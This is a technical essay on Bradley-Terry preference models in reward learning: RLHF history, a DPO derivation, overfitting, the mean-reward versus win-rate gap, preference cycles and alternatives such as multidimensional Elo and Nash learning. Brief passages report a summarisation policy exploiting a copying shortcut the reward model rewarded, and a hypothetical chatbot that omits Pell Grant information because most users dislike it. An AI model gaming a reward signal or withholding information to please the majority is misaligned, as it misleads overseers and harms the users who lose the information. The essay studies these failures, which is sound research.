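Statisticians predicted competitors' scores from their features long before language models existed. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) traces the idea to a 1973 paper by A. Springall. Springall made the score a weighted sum of features, so fitting the model becomes a logistic regression on the difference between the two competitors' features. The method can rate a new team from its line-up before the team has played a game.

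A standard reward model is close to Springall's model. As Lambert describes it, a language model takes the prompt and response and produces a long list of numbers, or features, at the last token. A single linear layer then turns these features into a score. The difference between two responses' scores is therefore a weighted sum of the differences between their features. The leaderboard regression is the special case in which the features only identify which model wrote the response. The main novelty in reward learning is that training changes the features as well as their weights.

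### From video clips to language models

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied the formula to agents that learn by trial and error to collect reward in Atari games and simulated robotics. They wanted to teach behaviour whose reward is hard to write down, such as a backflip. Contractors watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and chose the better clip in each. A network scored every moment of a clip, and the sum of these scores took the place of $r(x,y)$. The experiments with human judges took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time.

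Christiano and colleagues compared gaps in predicted reward to gaps in Elo points. They also handled the data much as a leaderboard does. When a contractor called two clips equally good, they gave each clip half a win, and when the contractor could not compare the clips, they left the pair out.

Two years later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, moved the method to text. Their early experiments confirmed what Bradley had found with food tasters, that people had trouble giving consistent marks on a fine scale. They therefore asked people to choose the best of four continuations, which also spread the cost of reading the prompt over more options. With four options, the Bradley-Terry probability becomes Luce's rule:

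$$P(b \text{ is chosen}) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i} e^{r(x,y_i)}}.$$

The judgements were noisy. The researchers agreed with each other on only about 60% of these four-way choices, where guessing would give 25% agreement. Even so, 5,000 choices were enough to train a policy whose stylistic continuations people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time.

Summarisation used 60,000 choices and was less clearly successful. The policy mostly copied whole sentences from the article. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy, in which case the reward model had learned the same shortcut.

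Later work used the same loss at a different scale. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback*, returned to comparing summaries in pairs. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, asked labellers to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt and split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of nine gives 36 pairs. Pairs from the same prompt are far from independent, and the reward model overfitted when the researchers shuffled them, so they processed all the pairs from one prompt together.

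### Direct preference optimisation

In all these systems, a second stage trains the policy to earn a high reward. Ziegler and colleagues added a penalty for drifting away from the original language model. If $\pi(y|x)$ is the policy's probability of producing response $y$ and $\rho(y|x)$ is the original model's, they maximised the average over the policy's own responses of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}.$$

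The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\rho$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The penalty keeps the policy producing the kinds of text covered by the reward model's training comparisons.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. Their derivation begins with the policy that maximises this objective exactly. For a single prompt, define

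$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\rho(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \rho(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$\beta \ln Z(x) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y|x) \ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi^*(y|x)}.$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The sum in the second is the divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$, which is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$. When $\beta = 1$, the probability it gives each response is the original probability times the response's Bradley-Terry strength $e^{r}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

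Ziegler and colleagues had already calculated the optimal policy for a known reward, as a yardstick for their training. Rafailov and colleagues used the relation in the opposite direction, reading the reward off the policy. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt and cancels from the difference. The reward-model loss becomes

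$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\rho(y^+|x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\rho(y^-|x)}\right).$$

Every quantity in this expression is a probability that a language model can compute. The developer trains the policy directly on this expression, with $\beta \ln(\pi/\rho)$ in place of the reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) also presents direct preference optimisation (DPO) as a consequence of this control problem.

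Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with original probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and $\beta = 1$. Then $Z = 2.79$, and the best policy produces the responses 17.9%, 29.2% and 52.9% of the time. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probabilities are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. Each is the original reward minus $\ln Z = 1.03$, so $\ln Z$ cancels when one is subtracted from another, and the gaps between the rewards are preserved. Adding 5 points to all three rewards would leave the policy unchanged.

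DPO has many variants. Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, class DPO as an offline method, meaning that it learns from a fixed set of comparisons, but they also describe online variants that collect new comparisons as the policy changes. Collecting new comparisons during training can matter a great deal. When Ziegler and colleagues trained one summarising policy this way and another with a fixed set, people preferred the first 71% of the time. For stylistic continuation, the choice made almost no difference.

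### One comparison per response

Leaderboards have far more comparisons per item than the preference data used to train reward models. Sun and colleagues cite an Arena record with 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, or more than 26,000 per model. In preference data, a response typically appears in only one comparison, so 80,000 responses yield 40,000 comparisons. Estimating a separate score for each response would take on the order of $N \ln N$ comparisons, or about 900,000.

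If every response had its own free score, the comparisons would be too few, and they would also split the responses into 40,000 unconnected pairs. Each pair would have one unbeaten member, so Ford's condition would fail in every pair. A reward model is therefore useful only because it generalises. Similar texts produce similar features, so comparing two essays affects the scores of other essays.

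The reward model also has to generalise across pairs to make up for the lack of repeated votes on each one. Suppose that 70% of people would prefer $y^+$ to $y^-$. If ten people vote and split 7 to 3, the best-fitting reward gap is 0.85, but with a single vote no finite gap fits best. A network trained on single votes can learn the right gap only if it treats this pair like other pairs on which judges disagreed. If it can memorise each pair separately, the gaps can grow without limit.

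Developers limit the gaps in several ways. The simplest is to train on the data only once. Christiano and colleagues penalised large weights, adjusting the penalty to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people make some mistakes even when the difference is obvious. This changes the predicted probability to $0.05 + 0.9\,\sigma$. A single label can then add at most $\ln 20$, about 3, to the loss, whereas under the plain formula there is no limit to how much one careless answer on an easy pair can add.

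DPO can have the same problem. If the gap between two rewards grows without limit, the policy's probability of the rejected response goes to zero relative to the preferred one. This happens for every positive $\beta$, so the penalty no longer keeps the policy near the original model. Sun and colleagues credit this warning about overfitting to Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), whose alternative, identity preference optimisation, aims for a fixed finite gap.

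Even with unlimited votes, comparisons between responses to the same prompt cannot determine the level of the scores for that prompt, because adding the same quantity $c(x)$ to every score for prompt $x$ leaves the loss unchanged. A reward model therefore has one free constant for every prompt, whereas a leaderboard has only one in total. If a poem scores 3 and a proof scores 1, that is no evidence that the poem is better of its kind. Shifting all rewards to a mean of zero, as Christiano and colleagues and Ziegler and colleagues did, sets the overall average, but the differences in level between prompts are still not determined by the comparisons and depend on the network.

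In principle, this freedom is harmless for tuning a policy, because the constant cancels from $\pi^*$ and does not affect which response to a prompt scores highest. The constant also cancels when an evaluator compares the average rewards of two policies over the same prompts by subtraction. If the policies answered different prompts, however, the difference includes the arbitrary constants.

### Mean reward and win rate

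A natural way to turn a reward model into a leaderboard is to average each generative model's rewards over many prompts. This can produce a different order from the votes, even if the reward model predicts every vote's probability perfectly. Suppose that A's lead over B depends on the prompt:

| Share of prompts | A's lead in reward | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | +6 | 99.8% |
| 60% | −2 | 11.9% |
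| All prompts | +1.2 (mean) | 47.1% (mean) |

A's mean reward is 1.2 higher than B's. If A led by 1.2 on every prompt, it would win 77% of comparisons, but it wins 47%. A Bradley-Terry fit to the votes would put A 21 Elo points behind B, although the difference in mean reward converts to a 208-point lead for A.

The two averages differ because the logistic function flattens out, so widening an already large lead barely raises the win rate but counts in full toward the mean reward. Cutting A's lead on its good prompts from 6 to 3 would reduce its mean lead to zero, but it would lower A's chance of winning on those prompts only from 99.8% to 95.3%, and its overall win rate by less than two percentage points.

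Whether the two orders agree depends on the mix of prompts. With these leads, A has the higher mean reward when its good prompts make up more than 25% of the total, but it wins most votes only when they exceed about 43%. If the leads are spread symmetrically around their mean, the model with the higher mean reward also wins more votes, although its rating lead is smaller than the mean reward implies. For example, a lead of 4 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest has a mean of 2, or 347 Elo points, but gives a win rate of 74%, or 183 points. In general, the two methods give the same gap only when the lead is the same on every prompt, which is the assumption behind using one constant per model.

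The difference affects training as well as evaluation. Policy tuning maximises mean reward minus the penalty, so it can favour a change that makes excellent responses even better over one that would win more votes. Overfitting makes this worse because the prompts with the most inflated reward gaps contribute most to the mean.

### Does reward learning need the Bradley-Terry model?

Sun and colleagues examined why the Bradley-Terry formula, used for players who meet repeatedly, should work on responses that are compared only once, and whether developers need it. They first set out its assumptions about judges: each response has a fixed true utility, each judge adds a personal bias to each utility and picks the response with the larger total, and the difference between a judge's two biases follows a logistic distribution. On this account, the randomness comes from drawing a different judge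 each time. The account therefore depends on the assumption that made Thurstone cautious about groups, which is that judges do not divide into camps.

Their main theorem concerns a neural network that computes scores from a fixed embedding, a list of $d$ numbers representing the prompt and response. As the number of comparisons $n$ grows, the error in the predicted preference probabilities shrinks, apart from logarithmic factors, at least as fast as

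$$n^{-\frac{(1+\alpha)\gamma}{(1+\alpha)\gamma + d}}.$$

Here $\gamma$ measures how smooth the true reward function is, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is larger when fewer comparisons have a nearly certain outcome. The network therefore also recovers differences between rewards. The proof assumes that training comes close to the best possible fit.

The bound shrinks slowly as the number of comparisons grows. With $\gamma = 2$ and $\alpha = 1$, halving it takes about 11 times as many comparisons in 10 dimensions and $2^{251}$ times as many in 1,000 dimensions. Language-model embeddings often have a thousand dimensions or more, so the theorem shows that the method is correct in the limit but doesn't explain why it works with tens of thousands of comparisons. Presumably the true reward depends on far fewer than $d$ directions in the embedding, but the theorem does not assume this.

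Sun and colleagues then argued that a reward model can choose the best of several responses without accurate probabilities, as long as it puts them in the right order. They call this property order consistency, and any increasing transformation of the true reward has it. They proved that a model that agrees closely with the annotators will also mostly agree with the true order, but only under demanding conditions. In one case covered by the theorem, the model must match 99.5% of the labels and the annotators must be right at least 97.3% of the time on nearly all pairs, and the guaranteed agreement with the true order is still only about 70%.

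The penalised objective and any mean over prompts also depend on the spacing of the rewards, not just their order. In the example with three responses, raising the top reward from 2 to 10 leaves the order unchanged, but it raises the best policy's probability of producing that response from 53% to 99.97%. The argument for order consistency holds for picking the best of a batch of samples, which is how Sun and colleagues tested their reward models.

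Their alternative to the Bradley-Terry loss is to train an ordinary classifier. Each comparison becomes two examples, one response labeled as a winner and the other as a loser, and the classifier learns to predict the label from a single response. The log-odds of winning serve as the reward. Developers can use any off-the-shelf classifier, including decision trees, which are hard to train with the pairwise loss.

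On a leaderboard, this method amounts to ranking by win rate. Given only the models' names, the classifier would learn each model's share of wins and rank D first in the four-model example, because D had faced only the weakest opponent. The method is safer in reward learning, where all the responses to a prompt usually come from the same source. Each response then faces the same range of opponents, so a better response has a higher chance of winning. If responses came from several generative models with uneven pairings, the classifier could again overrate those that had faced weak opponents.

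#### The experiments

Sun and colleagues compared the two methods in more than 12,000 runs. They generated responses with six language models: Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and a fine-tuned version of each. The prompts came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness collections. Existing reward models replaced human judges, and their scores served as the true rewards. A simulated judge chose the better response with probability $\sigma(\lambda\,\Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is the size of the difference between the two responses' rewards and $\lambda$ sets the judge's accuracy. The researchers trained small neural networks and decision trees on embeddings from Gemma 2B, used each to pick the best of 500 responses to a test prompt, and recorded how much the true reward improved.

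The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry networks. Their performance fell less as the share of wrong labels rose from 5% to 38%, and they still outperformed the Bradley-Terry networks when the number of comparisons varied from 5,000 to 40,000 at a fixed noise setting. The Bradley-Terry networks did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

We can learn little from this result about whether human preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, because the simulated judges followed it exactly. The classifiers' advantage must come from how the methods behave with limited, noisy data and a particular network. The researchers used one default configuration for each kind of network or tree, so better tuning might change the comparison. They also did not test the rewards in reinforcement learning, which would have required fine-tuning a language model for every run.

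Sun and colleagues also tried comparing responses to different prompts. Two responses to the same prompt are often about equally good, which makes the label unreliable. If rewards for a prompt follow a bell curve with standard deviation $1/\lambda$, judges label 67.5% of random pairs correctly, and 77.8% if the standard deviation doubles. Drawing the responses from different prompts widens the average gap in reward, and they proved that this makes labels more accurate for a broad family of symmetric, single-peaked distributions. In the experiments, cross-prompt comparisons gave better reward models. The gain was largest when the two responses to the same prompt were similar in quality, and it mostly disappeared when the researchers paired the best of ten responses with the worst.

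In principle, cross-prompt comparisons would also determine the constants $c(x)$, since they link the separate pools. However, these comparisons are harder to judge in practice than in the simulation. A golden reward model gives every text a number, so it can always compare a recipe with a legal argument, whereas a person may have no clear preference. If the golden model learned from same-prompt pairs, as reward models usually do, its reward levels for different prompts are partly arbitrary, and so are the cross-prompt labels based on them. The approach also does not carry over to DPO, because $Z(x)$ cancels only when both responses answer the same prompt.

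### Alternatives in 2026

In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert writes that most preference tuning still uses the Bradley-Terry loss. For problems with checkable answers, he describes outcome reward models, which learn from labels of "correct" or "incorrect" on individual solutions. These resemble the classifiers of Sun and colleagues, but their labels do not depend on an opposing response. The score is the probability that a solution is correct, so it has the same meaning for every prompt.

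*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) seeks a similar fixed scale for open-ended responses. It starts from the complaint that Bradley-Terry rewards are only relative, which makes it hard to set a threshold for an acceptable response. The proposed model gives each response a probability distribution over a fixed set of ratings. The probability that one response beats another is the chance that a rating drawn from its distribution is higher:

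$$P(y^+ \text{ beats } y^-) = \sum_{s} p(s\,|\,x,y^+) \sum_{s' < s} p(s'\,|\,x,y^-).$$

If the ratings are continuous and follow double-exponential distributions of fixed shape, this formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. A distribution can also have two peaks, which lets it represent a response that some judges like and others dislike. Discrete ratings allow ties. For example, two responses that are each equally likely to get any of five ratings tie 20% of the time. Preferences alone don't determine what a rating means, so the researchers labeled some of the training data "good", "normal" or "bad" to link parts of the scale to absolute quality.

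On four collections of test comparisons, a 32-billion-parameter version trained without the extra labels averaged 74.2%, against 68.6% for a 27-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model from DeepSeek. The Bradley-Terry model did better on two of the four, scoring 68.3% against 63.9% and 66.7% against 66.1%. The two systems also used different underlying language models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss.

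## Theory: what a single score per model cannot represent

Suppose model A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. If all three pairs meet equally often, each model wins half its games. The batch fit therefore gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair instead of 70%.

An uneven schedule turns this tie into a ranking. If A and B play 100 games and the other two pairs play ten each, A wins 73 of its 110 games, C wins 10 of 20 and B wins 37 of 110. The fit ranks them A, C, B, with A about 124 Elo points above B and C halfway between. It predicts that B beats C 41% of the time and that C beats A 41% of the time, but both true rates are 70%. If B and C play the 100 games instead, the order becomes B, A, C. The judges' preferences are the same in both cases, so the change in order comes entirely from the schedule.

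### Cycles from consistent judges

Cycles don't require confused judges. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, built two examples from the same nine numbers:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 7 |

In one example, each row is a policy that produces one of three responses at random, and the numbers give the quality of the responses. A single judge always picks the better response. Of the nine possible pairings between two policies' responses, A wins five against B, B wins five against C, and C wins five against A. No set of scores for the three policies can predict these results, even if a reward model has learned the quality of every response perfectly. Mean reward doesn't separate the policies either, because each averages 5.

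In the other example, each column holds one person's marks for three responses. The first person's order is C, A, B, the second's is B, C, A, and the third's is A, B, C. Each order is consistent, but two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Social choice theorists, who study how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, call this a Condorcet cycle. The columns could also represent three prompts on which one judge compares the same three models.

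### Preferences that are transitive but do not add up

The Bradley-Terry model demands more than an absence of cycles. Since odds multiply along a chain, log-odds must add, and the total around any three models must come back to zero:

$$\ln\frac{P_{AB}}{P_{BA}} + \ln\frac{P_{BC}}{P_{CB}} + \ln\frac{P_{CA}}{P_{AC}} = 0.$$

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that one score per model can reproduce all the win rates if and only if, for every three models A, B and C, the log-odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A sum to zero. If each of these has a 70% chance, the models form a cycle and the sum is 2.54. If A instead beats C 70% of the time, there is no cycle, but the sum is still 0.85. When estimated from 100 votes per pair, both sums have a standard error of about 0.38, so the cycle would be obvious, but the sum of 0.85 would be only a little over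 two standard errors from zero.

*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) defines weak stochastic transitivity as the rule that if A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. The strong form adds that A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The Bradley-Terry model satisfies the strong form, but win rates can satisfy it without fitting any set of scores, as in the example with three 70% win rates.

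A failure of additivity can also put the models in the wrong order. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes a family of cases in which A beats both B and C with probability $\gamma$, and B beats C with probability $\delta$. Both probabilities are above one half, so A should come first and C last. Suppose $\gamma = 0.55$ and $\delta = 0.9$, and each pair plays 100 games. A wins 110 games in all and B wins 135. The fitted ratings put B about 63 Elo points ahead of A and predict that B will win 59% of their games, although B wins 45%.

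On a balanced schedule, the fit orders models by total wins, so it makes this mistake whenever $\delta > 3\gamma - 1$. A model that narrowly beats every other model can rank below one that beats the weakest opponent by a wide margin. The mistake cannot happen if $\gamma$ is at least two-thirds.

### Voters with different tastes

Thurstone worried about groups divided into camps, and the pooled votes of such groups no longer fit the Bradley-Terry model even when every voter follows it. Suppose that half the voters prefer A to B and B to C, each at odds of 9 to 1. Odds multiply under the model, so these voters prefer A to C at 81 to 1. The other half have no preference. In the pooled votes, A beats B and B beats C 70% of the time each. The model then predicts that A beats C 84.5% of the time, but A wins only 74.4%. The discrepancy arises because pooling averages the voters' probabilities, and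 an average of logistic curves is not generally a logistic curve.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyzes how the Bradley-Terry fit combines such votes. It defines "hidden context" as anything that affects a judge's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the judge is or which criterion the judge applied. It proves that if judges compare all pairs equally often, the fit ranks items by their Borda counts, whatever the judges' preferences are. The Borda count is a voting rule that gives an item one point for every rival a voter ranks below it. Dividing an item's average points per voter by the number of rivals gives its chance of beating a randomly chosen rival.

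An item with a higher score has a higher predicted chance of beating every opponent. At the best fit, each item's expected wins equal its actual wins, so the item with the higher score must also have won more often. The theorem extends Zermelo's result about balanced tournaments to preferences that do not follow his formula.

The fit shares the well-known weaknesses of Borda counts, one of which is that the order of two items can depend on a third. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with five voters. Two rank the items A, B, C and three rank them C, A, B. C beats each rival by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner, the item that wins every head-to-head vote. But A beats B by five votes to none and so wins seven of its ten comparisons, while C wins six. The fit puts A first, about 53 Elo points above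 C, although C would lead if B were removed. The example belongs to Bertrand and colleagues' family, with $\gamma = 0.6$ and $\delta = 1$.

Comparisons also don't record how much each voter cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its users' preferences. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. If leaving it out saves 80% of users one unit of annoyance and deprives the other 20% of ten units of benefit, users lose 1.2 units on average, but they still vote four to one for leaving it out. The researchers proved that no method can always recover the order of average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The fit does recover that order if hidden context adds independent noise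 with the same distribution to every option, under a mild condition on the noise. In the grant example the distributions differ, because the noise is much larger for one option.

They propose a reward model that predicts a distribution of rewards for each response, as the ordinal model in the previous section does. They trained it on Anthropic's comparisons, half judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, without labels showing which was which. They then tested it on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture gave the harmful answer the higher reward for 25% of these prompts, compared with 4% for one trained only on the harmlessness data. Ranking responses by a value near the bottom of each predicted distribution reduced the 25% to 13% in the better of two versions, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to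 66%. When the same model ranked responses by their mean reward, the harmful answer came out ahead for 32% of the prompts, so the improvement came from using the low estimate.

### Adding more numbers per model

A direct response to cycles is to give each model more than one number. Balduzzi and colleagues' multidimensional Elo keeps the ordinary score and adds a pair of numbers $(u_i, v_i)$, or several pairs:

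$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma\big(\theta_i - \theta_j + u_i v_j - v_i u_j\big).$$

The extra term changes sign when $i$ and $j$ swap places, as it must for the two probabilities to add up to one. The formula reproduces the 70% cycle if all the scores are zero and the three models' pairs of numbers, plotted as points on a plane, lie 0.99 from the origin and 120 degrees apart. Each model then has a 70% chance of beating the next one around the circle.

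Balduzzi and colleagues tested multidimensional Elo on published results for eight Go programs, three of which earlier researchers had observed to form a cycle. A version of AlphaGo that used a value network beat a version that used a policy network in 70% of games. The policy version always beat the program Zen, and Zen beat the value version in 60% of games. Ordinary Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three match-ups. Multidimensional Elo predicted all three favourites correctly, with win rates of 72%, 98% and about 55%. Its closer fit is partly expected, because it used two extra numbers per program to fit only 28 pairs.

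Bertrand and colleagues drop the ordinary score and use only the pairs. When every $v_i$ is positive, their formula becomes

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma\big(v_i v_j (s_i - s_j)\big), \qquad s_i = u_i / v_i.$$

Here $s_i$ is a model's strength, which sets its place in the order, and $v_i$ is its consistency, which measures how reliably it beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. This handles the case where A beats everyone 55% of the time, because A can have the highest strength but a very low consistency, so that its lead in strength raises its win rate only slightly above 50%.

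They proved that a single pair of numbers per player can describe only a fully transitive game or a fully cyclic one, apart from borderline cases. This limitation showed when they hid 20% of the win rates in artificial games and predicted them from the rest. In a game that mixed three parts additive skill with one part cycle, ordinary Elo and the single pair both had a typical error of about 10 percentage points, and two pairs reduced it to about 3. With the proportions reversed, Elo's error was 25 points and the single pair's was 11. In games made of pure noise, extra numbers made predictions worse because the model fitted the noise.

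These systems can predict match-ups that a single score gets wrong, but they need more comparisons and may not produce a ranking. If the points surround the origin, as they do for the 70% cycle, there is no best model.

### Ratings from game theory and voting

Nash averaging, also from Balduzzi and colleagues, produces one number per model but changes the mix of opponents behind it. Imagine two players who each choose a team, meaning a set of probabilities $p_j$ for fielding each model, and who score the average log-odds of their team winning. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither player can improve alone. Where there are several, the method takes the one that spreads probability most evenly, $p^*$, and rates each model by its average log-odds against that team:

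$$\text{rating}_i = \sum_j p^*_j \ln\frac{P_{ij}}{P_{ji}}.$$

In the 70% cycle, Nash averaging gives each model a weight of one third and a rating of zero. If somebody adds an exact copy of C, B has two opponents it usually beats and A has two it usually loses to. With equal numbers of games per pair, the batch fit then puts B 70 Elo points above A, although neither model has changed. Nash averaging instead splits C's third between the two copies and leaves all the ratings at zero. However, it applies only to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) proposes a more general method that is also unaffected by copies.

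Nash averaging can lose detail and be unstable. If one model is favoured against every other, the best team consists of that model alone, and the ratings depend only on how each model does against it. When A beats both B and C 55% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, Nash averaging correctly puts A first but ties B with C. In one of Balduzzi and colleagues' examples, a tiny change in win rates lowers a model's rating by 1.5, or 261 Elo points, because the best team shrinks to a single model. They also acknowledge that the method takes the choice of weights away from the user, who may have good reasons to prefer different ones.

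Some voting methods always rank a Condorcet winner first. One of these, the Kemeny-Young method, chooses the order that contradicts the fewest pairwise preferences. For Lanctot and colleagues' five voters, the order C, A, B contradicts four preferences and A, C, B contradicts five. Finding the best order becomes impractical as the number of candidates grows. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that 16 candidates have about 21 trillion possible orders.

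Lanctot and colleagues' soft Condorcet optimisation replaces this search with a smooth loss. The Bradley-Terry fit minimises the first sum below, and their method minimises the second, where $\tau$ controls how sharply the curve rises:

$$\sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij}\,\big[-\ln \sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j)\big], \qquad \sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij}\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta_j - \theta_i}{\tau}\right).$$

In the first sum, the penalty for an upset keeps growing with the gap between the scores, reaching about 10 at a gap of 10. In the second, the penalty never exceeds 1, and the total is close to a count of contradicted preferences. Lanctot and colleagues proved that at the minimum of this second sum, a Condorcet winner's rating reaches the top of the permitted range.

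However, the second sum can have several local minima, and ordinary gradient descent may stop at one that isn't the lowest. On 865 real sets of rankings with at most ten items, the method's order reversed on average at most 4.3% of the pairs in the Kemeny-Young order at every pool size. It usually put the Condorcet winner first in pools of up to 500 items, but did so only 56% of the time in larger ones. The ratings only rank the models and no longer predict win rates. In the 70% cycle with equal numbers of games, even Kemeny-Young gives a three-way tie, because the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B contradict equally many preferences.

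Soft Condorcet optimisation may be only slightly better than Elo in practice. Lanctot and colleagues used 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a board game for seven players, to predict the finishing orders of games they had held back. On average, Elo put 8.34 of the 21 pairs of players in each game in the wrong order, compared with 8.10 for soft Condorcet optimisation and an expected 10.5 for random guessing.

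### Learning from preferences without a reward

Reward learning can also drop the single score. Munos and colleagues train a preference model, a network that takes a prompt and two responses and returns the probability that a person would prefer the first. It can represent any pattern of preferences, including a cycle. With enough data, its predictions don't depend on how often each pair appeared in training, whereas Bradley-Terry rewards do whenever their formula doesn't fit people's preferences.

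Since a cycle has no best response, the policy needs a different goal. Writing $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ for the chance that a response from policy $\pi$ beats one from $\pi'$, they look for

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\pi'}\, P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

This policy is a Nash equilibrium, so no rival can beat it more than half the time. In the cycle of three responses, it gives each response with probability one third.

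Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash policy serves a divided population better than a policy that maximises reward. In their example, the preferences of three nearly equal groups combine into a cycle, and a slight change in the groups' sizes changes which response has the highest Bradley-Terry reward. A policy that maximised reward would always give that response, while the Nash policy would keep mixing all three almost equally. The two policies differ less in practice because developers penalise movement away from the original model. If the groups make up 31.3%, 34.3% and 34.3% of the population, the highest and lowest rewards differ by only about 0.04. With a penalty weight of $\beta = 1$ and an original model that gives all three responses equally often, the best policy would give the top response only about 4% more often than the bottom one.

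Their algorithm finds the Nash policy by repeatedly comparing the current policy's responses with those of a blend of the current policy and the original model, then raising the probability of responses that win often. They proved that the method converges when the policy is a simple table of probabilities, and tested a neural-network version on summarisation. A large language model acting as judge preferred the best of these policies to one trained on a reward model 59.8% of the time. Munos and colleagues caution that this was not a fair comparison because the two approaches relied on different learned models. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) later found a possible instability in a simpler version, in which the policy plays only against itself, and proposed a more stable update.

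Comparing responses directly also takes more computation. A reward model can rank 500 responses by scoring each one once, but a preference model would need 124,750 comparisons to cover every pair. A knockout contest needs only 499 comparisons, but if the preferences contain cycles, the winner may depend on how the responses are paired.

### The case for one number

The single score has a precise meaning even when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. In the uneven schedule at the start of this section, the fit was wrong about two of the three match-ups but reproduced each model's total number of wins exactly. Munos and colleagues proved a matching result for rewards. If both responses in every comparison come from one policy, the fitted rewards give each response's true win rate against that policy, provided that the data is unlimited and every response has its own free score. The scores summarise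 how each competitor does against a particular mix of opponents, and sandwich errors measure the uncertainty of that summary. A leaderboard that samples pairs unevenly, as Arena does, needs to state which mix its scores describe.

A single score is also easy to use. *Deviation Ratings* says Elo is popular because anyone can estimate a win probability by comparing two ratings. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) still describes Elo as widely used, including for language models, alongside the newer methods from voting and game theory. None of those methods provides everything that Elo does. Soft Condorcet optimisation doesn't provide win probabilities, multidimensional Elo may not produce a ranking, and Nash averaging can fail to distinguish among models below the top. Whether such a loss is worthwhile depends on how far real preferences depart from the single-score model.

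### How often cycles occur

Chance alone can produce many cycles. If a judge finds three responses equally good and picks a winner at random for each pair, two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so a quarter of such triples will look intransitive. If the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly and prefers A to B and B to C with 70% probability, a single set of three judgements still forms a cycle 15% of the time. A cycle among single votes is therefore no evidence against the model, and testing for intransitivity requires repeated comparisons.

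Recent work on model judges finds intransitivity that fits this pattern. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested two OpenAI models as judges in four scenarios with different gaps in ability between the competing models. GPT-4-Turbo made intransitive judgements in all four, and generally made more when the competitors were closer in ability. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was more intransitive, to about the same degree in every scenario. The study attributes this to its inability to tell good responses from bad ones, which left its choices subject to its biases. Random choices between similar responses would also produce more cycles among close competitors, so this result does not establish that the judges had stable cyclic preferences. Changing the judges' instructions brought only limited improvement in an earlier trial of six prompt templates cited in *ELSPR* (2025).

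Munos and colleagues' summarisation results also contain a cycle. Their judge preferred the self-play policy to one of the averaged policies, that averaged policy to the reward-trained one, and the reward-trained policy to the self-play one. Each margin was about one percentage point, so the cycle could be noise.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers an explanation for cycles in a language model's own choices. It treats the choices as a mixture of several coherent orders, any of which may govern a particular answer. A single model judge's pooled choices could then form a cycle even though each order is consistent, as majority votes can in a divided electorate.

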